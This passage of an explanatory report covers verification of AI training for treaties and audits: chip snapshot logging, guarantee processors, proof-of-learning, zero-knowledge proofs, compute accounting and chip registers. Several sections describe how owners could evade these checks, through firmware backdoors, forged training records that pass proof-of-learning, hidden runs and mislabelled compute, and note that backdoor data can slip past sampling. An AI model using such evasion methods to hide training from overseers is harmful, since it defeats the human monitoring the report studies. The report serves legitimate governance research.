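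Inspectors also don't have to spot every tampered chip. If they recognised only one in ten, they could compensate by inspecting about 1,200 chips a month instead of 125. But they couldn't detect an attack that left no trace, however many inspections they did. Side-channel attacks are the most worrying example, because they can sometimes reveal a chip's secret key without damaging it. Shavit lists resistance to these attacks among the priorities for chip designers. According to Ansari, the security features in today's AI chips were built to protect cloud customers from each other, and offer little protection against the chip's owner.

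### Chipmakers who help the owner

A chipmaker could defeat the logging for every chip at once. It might write firmware that stops taking snapshots when it receives a secret command, or build the same weakness into the circuits. Each chip would have a valid signature and no sign of damage, so inspecting more of them would not help. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

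Under a treaty between the United States and China, both countries would have this suspicion. Nvidia is American, so China would have to trust that Nvidia's firmware treated American and Chinese owners alike. Huawei, one of the five chip designers in Epoch AI's database, is Chinese, so the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

Shavit recommends building chips around security components with published designs, so that each side can search them for backdoors, but does not claim that this solves the problem. Such designs include Google's OpenTitan and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use. Both sides would still need to check that the finished chips matched the published design, for example by taking some of them apart.

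A single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so monitors could concentrate on a small number of production lines. However, China is trying to build up its own chip production.

### A separate guarantee processor

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose moving the monitoring off the AI chip. They would seal each chip, or a small group of chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a much simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also inspect parts of the chip's internal state. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

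The guarantee processor has three advantages over random snapshots. It monitors the chip continuously, so the verifier doesn't depend on a snapshot being taken at the right time. Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X FLOPs" without revealing the exact number. Since the processor is separate from the AI chip, its designers could publish every detail of it while Nvidia or Huawei kept their own designs secret.

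Governments could also program the processor to enforce rules, for instance by blocking any run above a certain size unless several states had approved it. Petrie and colleagues treat this as optional. States would probably agree more easily to a processor that only verifies training runs, because it would give them no new power to switch off each other's computers.

Owners would still have physical access, and the design depends on the enclosure. An owner who opened it without setting off its sensors could take the keys and sign false statements. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security could take several years to develop and that early versions may have to compromise on it. As a possible first step, they describe a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras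 in place of a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much training would slow down if all of a chip's data had to pass through a second processor.

### Has anyone built this?

Nobody seems to have publicly built a chip that logs its weights at random and resists tampering by its owner. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and placed both Shavit's snapshots and guarantee processors in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Many of the components already exist. The H100, for example, has built-in keys, checks that its firmware is signed, and can attest to what it is running.

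Scher and Thiergart had earlier estimated how long various mechanisms would take to design and put into use:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Logging weights on chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Chips that stop working after tampering | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Guarantee processors | Medium | 2–5 years |

"Medium" means that the mechanism needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that governments respond as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart say that they have low confidence in most of them. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that getting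 enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

If the need were urgent, governments would probably have to start with a cruder method. Scher and Thiergart think logging weights on existing chips would be worth trying, despite their weaker security, and emphasise that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

### What could a volunteer gain?

A developer that wanted customers to believe its account of a training run could use the same firmware without a treaty. It would publish each signed hash as the chip produced it, and later release the transcript or show it to an auditor.

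Open-1B, the small public model from earlier, trained on 48 H100s for about four weeks. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the run would have produced about 130 hashes. Anyone could then start from the last checkpoint before a snapshot, repeat fewer than 100 training steps, and check whether the resulting weights had the same hash. This works because Open-1B's training is exactly repeatable. In an ordinary run, tiny rounding differences would change the hash, so the developer would also have to reveal the shard for a checker to compare approximately.

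The signed hashes would improve on a developer's own statement in two ways. They would establish time order, because the developer would have published each hash before knowing how the rest of the run would turn out. They would also provide much better evidence of correspondence, because they would show that a real chip held the hashed weights during the run. A developer that invented a training history afterward would have no matching hashes. Closed developers could benefit too, because an auditor could check the shards without the public seeing them.

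The hardware's weaknesses also matter less here, because a company that wants to exaggerate its openness is unlikely to own an ion-beam laboratory. Ansari expects commercial cheats to rely mostly on modified firmware and software flaws, which existing techniques can in principle block. Customers might therefore reasonably accept a chip's signature without an inspection, even though a rival state would not.

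But a volunteer chooses what to publish, so the hashes would not prove that nothing had been left out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the report by Petrie and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement in which the guarantee processor issues a signed certificate and the owner decides whether to show it to anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests making omissions visible by recording on each certificate how many chip-hours the work took. An owner that withheld a certificate could not then account for all of its computing time. However, customers could notice the gap only if they knew how many chips the developer had.

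## Can a training record be checked without repeating the whole run?

A verifier can catch a training record that is false in many places by re-running a small random sample of it, but a record that is false in only one or two places will usually pass. This problem affects both an inspector testing the transcript that a chip's owner offers to explain a hash logged on the chip and an auditor testing the training history that a developer has published.

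### Proof-of-learning

The basic method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it for commercial disputes. The owner of a stolen model might need to show that they trained it, or a company might want to check whether the outside computers it rented did the work.

During training, the prover saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data the model received in each step. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. To check a segment, the verifier loads its starting checkpoint, trains on the declared data for the declared number of steps, and compares the result with the declared final checkpoint of that segment.

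The verifier measures the distance between the weights the prover declared and the weights it recomputed. Suppose a model had two weights, which the prover declared as 0.50 and 0.20 and the verifier recomputed as 0.53 and 0.24. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the verifier would accept the segment.

The verifier has to allow some tolerance because rounding differences make runs hard to reproduce. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on two image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps. They compared the distance between the repeated and original weights with the distance between two independently trained models. The repeated weights were only about 0.1% as far apart when single steps were repeated, but 96% as far apart when the smaller classifier's entire run was repeated with the same data and starting weights.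 By this measure, an honest repetition was easy to recognise over a short segment but looked almost like an unrelated model over the whole run.

The verifier also tests whether the initial weights look random. This catches a prover who claims that its finished weights were the starting point. One of the classifiers failed the test after one training step, and the other after seven on average. If a run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to a random start. Such a chain would fill the gap left by certificates that cover only fine-tuning, if the earlier developer had kept a record.

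### False records that passed

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as honest training, but they did not prove it. Later in 2021, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced false records that passed the check, using much less computation than training takes.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that a verifier could block those particular records with stricter settings. But they also produced false records of their own that passed under many different settings and took even less computation to make. The team included all seven people who wrote the original proposal.

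The tolerance was a large part of the problem because it has to be loose enough to accept the rounding differences in an honest run, and a false record can pass if it stays within the same margin. To set the tolerance safely, a verifier would need to know how large those rounding differences can be at each point in training. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody understood this well enough to set a tolerance that provably separates honest records from false ones.

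A cheater could also predict which segments the verifier would check under the original rule. To save work, the verifier re-ran only those in which the weights had changed most.

Sampling was still sensible, and later systems have kept it, with changes meant to fix these weaknesses. Many choose segments unpredictably, require the prover to commit to more in advance, or reduce the tolerance.

### Testing for memorised data

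Re-running segments takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues looked for tests light enough to run on every segment. Language models predict a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect gradually fades. The main test uses this pattern. For each piece of text, the verifier subtracts the model's error on that text from its average error on text kept out of training. If the record is accurate, this score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text.

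The researchers also looked for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints. They tried these tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models. Their GPT-2 experiments covered four kinds of false record:

| What was false | Result |
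|---|---|
| The record joined two different runs together | Caught, because the weights jumped and the model showed no memory of the earlier data |
| Some checkpoints did not come from training | Caught, because the memorisation pattern was missing |
| The record listed data that the model had not trained on | Usually flagged, even when only a small share of a segment's data was missing |
| The model had trained on extra, undeclared data | Missed by the memorisation test, but caught by re-running the segment |

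The last kind matters most under a treaty, because a state would want to hide forbidden data. A verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised text that the verifier has never seen. In the experiments, large changes in the weights showed which segment to re-run, even when undeclared data made up only 5% of it. But the researchers warn that a modest amount of data spread over a few segments would escape detection.

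The new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. They cannot reliably detect a few copyrighted documents, the small amount of data needed for a backdoor, or small direct edits to the weights. A dishonest developer might also combine several methods or misreport settings to disguise a suspicious change. Memorisation is also weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less at each step.

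More recent work also suggests that statistical tests cannot replace recomputation. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, 2,700 times. Some of the runs they submitted for checking were fabrications that reused statistics from genuine training. These scored as normal as honest runs on every statistical detector the team tried, and only re-running segments exposed them. The detectors used different statistics from the memorisation tests, so this does not show that those tests would also fail.

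### When the cheat has the true record

Proof-of-learning is typically designed to catch a thief who has the finished model but does not know how its owner trained it. For the thief, faking a training record is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training. But a state hiding a forbidden run has the true record to work from, and the resources needed for a forgery may not deter it.

Shavit therefore defines a stricter standard, called proof of training transcript. The verifier should accept only the record of the actual run, or one very close to it, even if the prover knows the true record and uses more compute on the forgery than on the run. In 2023, Shavit thought a method that was both efficient and hard to fool might be a long way off. None of the newer systems described below has met this standard for a frontier run.

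Forgery would be harder if the prover had to commit to its settings and the order of its data before training starts. The firmware that takes weight snapshots could log a hash of this commitment, which would prove that the commitment came before the weights. The prover could still commit to one dataset and train on another, but then training on the declared data would not produce the logged weights.

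The other precaution is to generate the starting weights from a short random seed with a public formula, so that the prover cannot pass off partly trained weights as a fresh start. Otherwise, it might report a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs as ten separate runs of 5×10<sup>25</sup>, each within a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>.

Choi and colleagues combine the two precautions. The prover hashes its whole dataset together with a number it chooses, and the result is the seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore both of these. If the prover later substituted a more acceptable dataset, the original starting weights would not match the new seed.

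Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily for their leading models, weakens both precautions. The model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from its own attempts, so much of the training data does not exist when the run begins. A developer could commit to the tasks, the scoring software and the random seeds in advance, then commit to each batch of attempts as the model produced it. But by then the developer would know the model's current weights, which would make it easier to tailor the data. The verifier would also have to regenerate some of the attempts to confirm that the model had produced them.

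Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrives in large batches by calculating a new seed for each batch, but they say it does not apply to reinforcement learning. A verifier has to rely more on recomputation to check reinforcement learning runs.

Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The prover has to commit to its record without knowing how the verifier will examine it. Even imperfect tests might deter a state that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it.

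### How many segments are enough?

Nguyen and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance of choosing at least one false segment:

P = 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>

Here s is the share of segments that are false and k is the number of segments the verifier re-runs. The formula assumes that the prover commits to the record before learning which segments the verifier will choose. To ensure this, Nguyen and colleagues select the segments using a random number generated only after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. P is the chance of catching the cheat only if a false segment also fails when the verifier re-runs it.

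Suppose a record has 1,000 segments. The formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice. If it avoids repeats, its chances are slightly better:

| False segments | Segments re-run | Chance of detection (formula) | Chance without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 63% | 65% |
| 10 | 300 | 95% | 97% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 300 | 26% | 30% |

If only one of the 1,000 segments is false, the verifier has to re-run 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, which takes almost as much compute as repeating the whole run. Checking 100 segments at random would miss it nine times out of ten. This is a serious weakness because small changes can matter a great deal. For example, the few data points needed for a backdoor could easily fit in one segment.

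A prover might also leave a large part of the run, such as half, out of its record and hide the gap in one segment. Every other segment could be genuine, so random checks would probably miss the gap, but the weights would probably change by a suspicious amount across it. The verifier should therefore re-run the segments that look most unusual as well as some chosen at random.

The computation needed for checking depends on the length of the segments. Re-running 300 segments out of 1,000 takes 30% as much computation as the original run. If the prover had divided the same run into 100,000 segments and 1% of them were false, 300 checks would still have a 95% chance of catching at least one, but would take only 0.3% as much computation as the original run. Shorter segments also allow a tighter tolerance, because rounding differences have less time to grow.

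But shorter segments require more checkpoints. Shavit notes that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes, and 100,000 checkpoints of one terabyte each would fill 100 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by having the prover commit to its checkpoints after each pass through the training data. The prover then learns which segments the verifier wants to check and deletes the other checkpoints. This cut storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would have required.

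Shorter segments do not make the smallest changes easier to catch. If the prover falsified a single training step, the chance that a verifier choosing segments at random will catch it equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats.

### Removing the tolerance

If the verifier can reproduce training exactly, it does not need a tolerance. It can hash the recomputed weights, compare the hash with the declared one, and reject the segment if a single bit differs. This removes the margin of error that allowed earlier false records to pass.

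In 2021, making repeated training runs match exactly was not practical. Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic setting in PyTorch, the most popular software for training models. The setting cut the difference between repeated runs of their smaller classifier by about 40%, but it did not help with the larger one, and it slowed training considerably.

Open-1B has since shown that exact reproduction is possible for a language model, at about a fifth of the normal speed. Hashing the model's state at every step added more time, making training about 6.7 times slower in total. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this added time by doing the hashing on the AI chips.

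Some of the slowdown comes from the project's goal of getting identical results on very different machines. For instance, Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the team made Nvidia chips and ordinary processors do the same. A verifier with the same type of chip as the prover would not need to make different hardware match.

Exact repetition on matching hardware can add much less overhead, at least for small models. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes models that came out identical when researchers retrained them on the same hardware. For one model, they replaced a single nondeterministic operation with a deterministic version, which added about 1% to the training time. They put the overhead of PyTorch's general deterministic setting at 20–30%. It is not clear that a run on 100,000 chips could get near 1%,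 since the chips also have to combine their results in a fixed order.

A 1% slowdown would be easy to accept under a treaty, but a fivefold slowdown would make a frontier run several times more expensive. Governments could still accept this for the few largest runs, particularly if the agreement was meant to slow development.

Exact matching also does not solve the sampling problem. If Open-1B's volunteers picked steps at random, 80,957 checks, as many as there are steps in the run, would cover only about 63% of the steps because many checks would be repeats. Someone therefore has to coordinate the checks for the audit to be complete.

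### Checking fine-tuning in the cloud

Companies often pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check samples of the work without seeing the weights.

A large model does not fit inside a typical trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The provider trains the model at close to normal speed on ordinary AI chips, saves the numbers that pass between blocks, and sends their hashes to the customer.

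Later, the customer chooses some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment in the provider's data centre confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, recomputes the blocks, and tells the customer only whether the results agree. Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on real hardware with several open models and report that it slowed training only slightly.

AFTUNE compares results within a tolerance, which leaves a dishonest provider some room to cheat, though less than longer blocks would. As with Atlas, the recording system described earlier, the customer has to trust the processor, and the record covers only the fine-tuning, starting from a published hash of the original model.

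### Proofs instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a tenant could prove to a landlord that their salary is above a certain amount without disclosing the salary. In principle, a developer could likewise prove that a committed dataset produced a committed set of weights, while keeping both secret. The verifier would not need to re-run anything or set a tolerance, and the proof could cover every step, so that even a single false one would be detected.

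The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, which took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take 2.3 years, and Open-1B is a much larger model than VGG-11. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques.

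Proofs are more manageable for fine-tuning. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report proofs for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in less than a fifth of a second. As with AFTUNE, the proof starts from an existing public model and does not cover that model's training.

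A zero-knowledge architecture has also been proposed for frontier pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Its overhead is projected rather than measured on a run of that size.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove the finished model's test score instead. The developer first commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then chooses the test questions. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion.

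This could help verify compliance with a limit on model scores, or let a company prove an advertised result without releasing its model. It provides no evidence of correspondence, because the same weights would get the same score however the developer trained them. A state could also submit a weak model and hide a stronger one.

Proofs of inference (the use of a finished model) are further along. Anthropic's FlashProve, from November 2026, can prove that a model produced a given output, but this takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time. Proving every output would take far too much GPU time, but proving a random 1% would add only about 70–95% to the GPU time needed to run the model. This might be useful under an agreement that allowed a data centre to run only approved models, though it would not show how those models were trained.

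### Checking records that have to stay secret

For large runs, re-running segments is still more practical, but it requires a computer that can read the prover's data and weights. A company could let a trusted auditor see them, as Choi and colleagues assume, but rival states would need another arrangement.

Shavit's answer is a jointly trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have examined and that neither side controls alone. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so the prover's secrets cannot leave with the inspectors. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could supervise it together. A check would go as follows:

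1. The prover gives the verifier hashes of its settings, data and checkpoints, without revealing the originals.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to check and gives the cluster the matching hashes.
3. The prover loads the original files onto the cluster, which confirms that they match.
4. The cluster re-runs the segments and compares the results with the declared checkpoints, or with the weights that a chip logged.
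5. The cluster reports only whether the prover passed or failed.

The cluster can then test for compliance, for example by searching a random sample of the data for forbidden material or by running a test on the finished model. Again, the verifier would learn only the result. The prover and verifier would have to agree on the test programs beforehand, since a badly written one could leak secrets through its results.

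The cluster may have to be quite large. A thousand H100s working at full speed would take about 17 days to re-run 0.3% of a training run the size of Grok 4's, and almost five years to re-run 30% of it. Dividing runs into short segments is therefore close to essential for checking frontier models this way.

The cluster's chips should also match the prover's, to keep rounding differences small or allow exact repetition. Shavit suggests building a separate cluster for each type of chip but acknowledges that maintaining them could be difficult. A state might use a chip it designed itself and does not want to share. The verifier would then have to trust the prover's chips or accept a looser comparison on different ones.

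Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the verifier to use a smaller cluster. When the verifier picks a segment, the prover re-runs it on its own computers and saves checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and they repeat the process until the segment is small enough for the verifier to re-run. If each round divides a segment into 100 parts, two rounds reduce 10,000 steps to one. The prover would do most of the computation, but the verifier would directly check only a tiny part of the original segment. Choi and colleagues propose this as future research and have not tested it.

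## How is computing power accounted for?

Counting the FLOPs in a training transcript shows whether one declared run stayed within an agreed limit. To look for undeclared runs, the verifier has to add up the work done by all the prover's chips and compare it with what they could have done in the same period.

### Two ways to count one run

One method starts from the model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the standard formula:

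C = 6 × N × D

C is the total number of FLOPs, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The formula ignores some smaller computations, such as relating each token to earlier ones in a long document, so the result is approximate.

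The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × hours × peak FLOPs per hour × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other.

If a developer reports the model's size, the amount of data and the chip-hours, anyone can combine the two formulas to calculate the utilisation. A result above 100% is impossible, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. A very low result suggests the chips had spare capacity for other work.

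### A worked example

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, is now well behind the leading models, but its technical report contains nearly all the figures needed. DeepSeek (2024) gives the following for pre-training:

| Quantity | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 671 billion |
| Weights active for each token | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion |
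| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Chip-hours | 2.664 million (about 54 days) |

The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only some of its weights. N is therefore the 37 billion weights used per token. Using the total of 671 billion by mistake would make the result 18 times too high and wrongly put the run over a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs.

With the right value, the first formula gives:

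6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs

Dividing this by 2.664 million hours, or 9.59 billion seconds, gives about 343 trillion operations a second for each chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak 16-bit speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Utilisation was therefore about 34%. Large runs commonly achieve 30% to 50%, so the reported figures are plausible.

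The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process about twice as fast. If all the arithmetic had been 8-bit, the same run would have reached only 17% of the peak. A verifier therefore needs to know which number formats the developer used.

This check would expose a gross understatement. If DeepSeek had declared a tenth as many tokens for the same chip-hours, the implied utilisation would have been about 3%. But a developer whose chips ran at 45% utilisation could claim 34% and hide about a quarter of the work. It could also understate the tokens and the chip-hours by the same proportion, leaving the utilisation unchanged. Agreement between the two counts shows only that the developer's figures are consistent. To verify them, the verifier has to check the tokens by recomputation and get evidence of the chip-hours from a source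 other than the developer.

Realistic utilisation also makes forbidden runs easier to catch by inspecting chips, because each run needs more of them. The earlier calculation, which applied Shavit's formula to a run the size of Grok 4's, assumed chips working at full speed. At 34% utilisation, finishing the run in 30 days would take about 560,000 chips instead of 193,000, and inspectors would need to check about 42 chips a month instead of 125. A cautious verifier would still plan for higher utilisation, because a state might run its chips more efficiently than DeepSeek did.

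### What the total leaves out

After pre-training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to teach the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training, in which it learned to respond in ways people prefer. This brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, but DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

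Whether to count such experiments depends on the purpose of the limit. If governments want to know how much training went into a particular model, they might reasonably ignore a failed experiment with a different design. But if they want to slow AI development as a whole, the experiments matter a great deal, because developers learn from them how to train better models with the same amount of computation.

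Discarded work creates a similar gap. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat training. If a developer did have to, the hardware count would include both attempts at the repeated steps, while a count based on the finished model's training data would include only one. A run that failed completely would not appear in the record of any released model.

A model can also benefit from computation spent on another model. During post-training, DeepSeek used outputs from one of its R1 models, which work through problems at length, to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 chip-hours do not include R1's training. In a more extreme case, a developer could train a small model on the answers of a very large one it had also trained, and report only the small model's compute. A rule could require developers to add the large model's compute, but if ten small models learned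 from the same large one, the sum of their totals would count the large model's compute ten times.

The first formula undercounts the computation used in reinforcement learning if it is applied only to the training data, because the model generates much of that data itself. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. Suppose a model generates 16 equally long answers to a question and the developer trains it on only the best one. For each token of that answer, generating all 16 answers takes about 32 operations per weight, and training takes about six. The formula would count only the six and miss 84% of the work. A developer would need to report the number of tokens the model generated as well as the number it was trained on.

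### Accounting for a whole company

Counting everything a company does with its chips avoids most of these disputes about which computation belongs to which model. Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, propose a way to do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026). Their scheme is meant to let companies show that they have moved computing power away from making AI more capable.

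The company would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would record the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. For research, it would also list the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it would list the model and the number of tokens. The log would also link related jobs. If an employee asked an AI agent to improve a training method and the agent launched 50 experiments, an auditor could trace all 50 back to that agent.

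AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job by whether it advances capabilities, which includes training stronger models, preparing their data and testing better algorithms. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work, so a company could not exempt a project by pointing to its safety benefits. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

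Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the share of its computing power that went to each use, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. The proposal includes an invented example of what a company might report before and after a slowdown:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
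| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research and development that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customer use counts toward that total if, for example, the company later trains a model on the conversations.

To calculate these percentages, the company must convert different chips into a common unit, and its choice of conversion rate can change the result. Suppose the company uses 100 new chips for research and 400 H100s to serve customers. If one new chip counts as two H100s, research accounts for 33% of the total. If it counts as four, because the company measures speed with a different number format, research accounts for 50%. The proposal therefore requires companies to publish their conversion rates.

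Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not advancing capabilities. The company would choose them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. A mislabelled project that used a tenth of the computing power in this category would have a 96% chance of being among the 30, but one that used a hundredth would have only a 26% chance. Even if a mislabelled project were chosen, readers could recognise the error only if the company described the project honestly.

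An earlier proposal from the same group relies less on labels. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. Auditors would not have to decide whether that research was really about safety, because a company would have little reason to pass off its best capabilities research as safety work if competitors could read it.

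### Why the basic version is too weak

Dean and Larsen judge that their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. A company gains little by hiding research when it may do as much as it likes, but under a cap, every capabilities project it passes off as other work gives it an advantage over its competitors.

Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge. Two of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most require no outright lie. Staff could classify borderline projects generously, or the company could do its research on computers outside the scheme. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a competitor's publicly available model for its own AI research. The competitor would truthfully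 report that computing power as serving a customer.

Auditors also need a log that the company cannot rewrite, and today's chips do not provide one. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no such log built in, and anyone with full control of the server can reset or forge the activity counters on its chips. An auditor who compares the company's log with those counters may therefore be comparing two records that the company controls.

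Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat, but auditors would have to test this in practice. If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities could really be using 21%. That would still be a large reduction from 66%, so auditors could confirm that a major slowdown had taken place.

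An error of 6% would be much too large to rule out a single forbidden run. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in just over nine months at DeepSeek-V3's utilisation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also argues that treaties need to verify more than broad totals, such as a model's training FLOPs or the split between training and other uses. It says these totals are insufficient against covert development, and that verifiers need tamper-proof evidence about individual jobs.

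The scheme has a more modest purpose than a permanent treaty. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, and they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

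### A register of chips

An auditor can classify only the computing power it knows about, so Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that visible chips are doing what the company says and checking that no chips are hidden. In the voluntary setting, an auditor could look for hidden chips by comparing the log with invoices, rental contracts and electricity bills. Under a treaty, a state could keep all these records secret or forge them, so the verifier needs a list of chips that does not depend on the owner.

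Shavit proposes that an international group of governments build this list by counting chips as they come off the production lines, for example by keeping cameras on the most important machines. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient AI training. The group would also track sales of the specialised equipment needed to make these chips, so that no country could build a new factory unnoticed.

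Chips leave these factories as part of a silicon wafer, a thin disc that other companies cut up and package. These companies are more numerous and more spread out than the factories, so the wafers and chips would need secure transport with a record of who held them at each stage. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its buyer, the group would enter its serial number and owner in the register, and update the entry if the owner later sold or broke the chip.

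Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, and their inspections help keep it accurate. Shavit suggests an investigation if an owner claims to have lost or destroyed a large number of chips.

The verifier can also use the register to check whether the owner has declared all its work:

Available chip-hours = declared work + idle time + unexplained time

Small errors in record-keeping could conceal substantial training runs. A country with a million H100s has 720 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its declared work and idle time account for 98% of them, the other 2% is 14.4 million chip-hours, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training five times.

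Falsely reported idle time could hide even more computing. If the country reported its chips as idle for 7% of the month, as in Dean and Larsen's example, that would be about 50 million chip-hours, enough for almost 19 such runs. The verifier would need separate evidence that the chips had been idle, such as measurements of their power use.

An owner could also hide work inside declared jobs by overstating how many chip-hours they took. Comparing a job's declared chip-hours with its FLOPs would help detect this, because a large overstatement would make utilisation look suspiciously low. As with DeepSeek-V3, though, the comparison would reveal only large discrepancies.

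### Chips missing from the register

Smuggling might leave the world total correct but list chips under the wrong owner. If a company in one country registers 10,000 chips and secretly sends them to another, the register overstates the first country's capacity and understates the second's. Inspectors could discover this by asking to see some of the chips, but they might not learn where the chips had gone. The chipmaker might not be able to tell them either, because vendors lose sight of how their chips are used after shipping them, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

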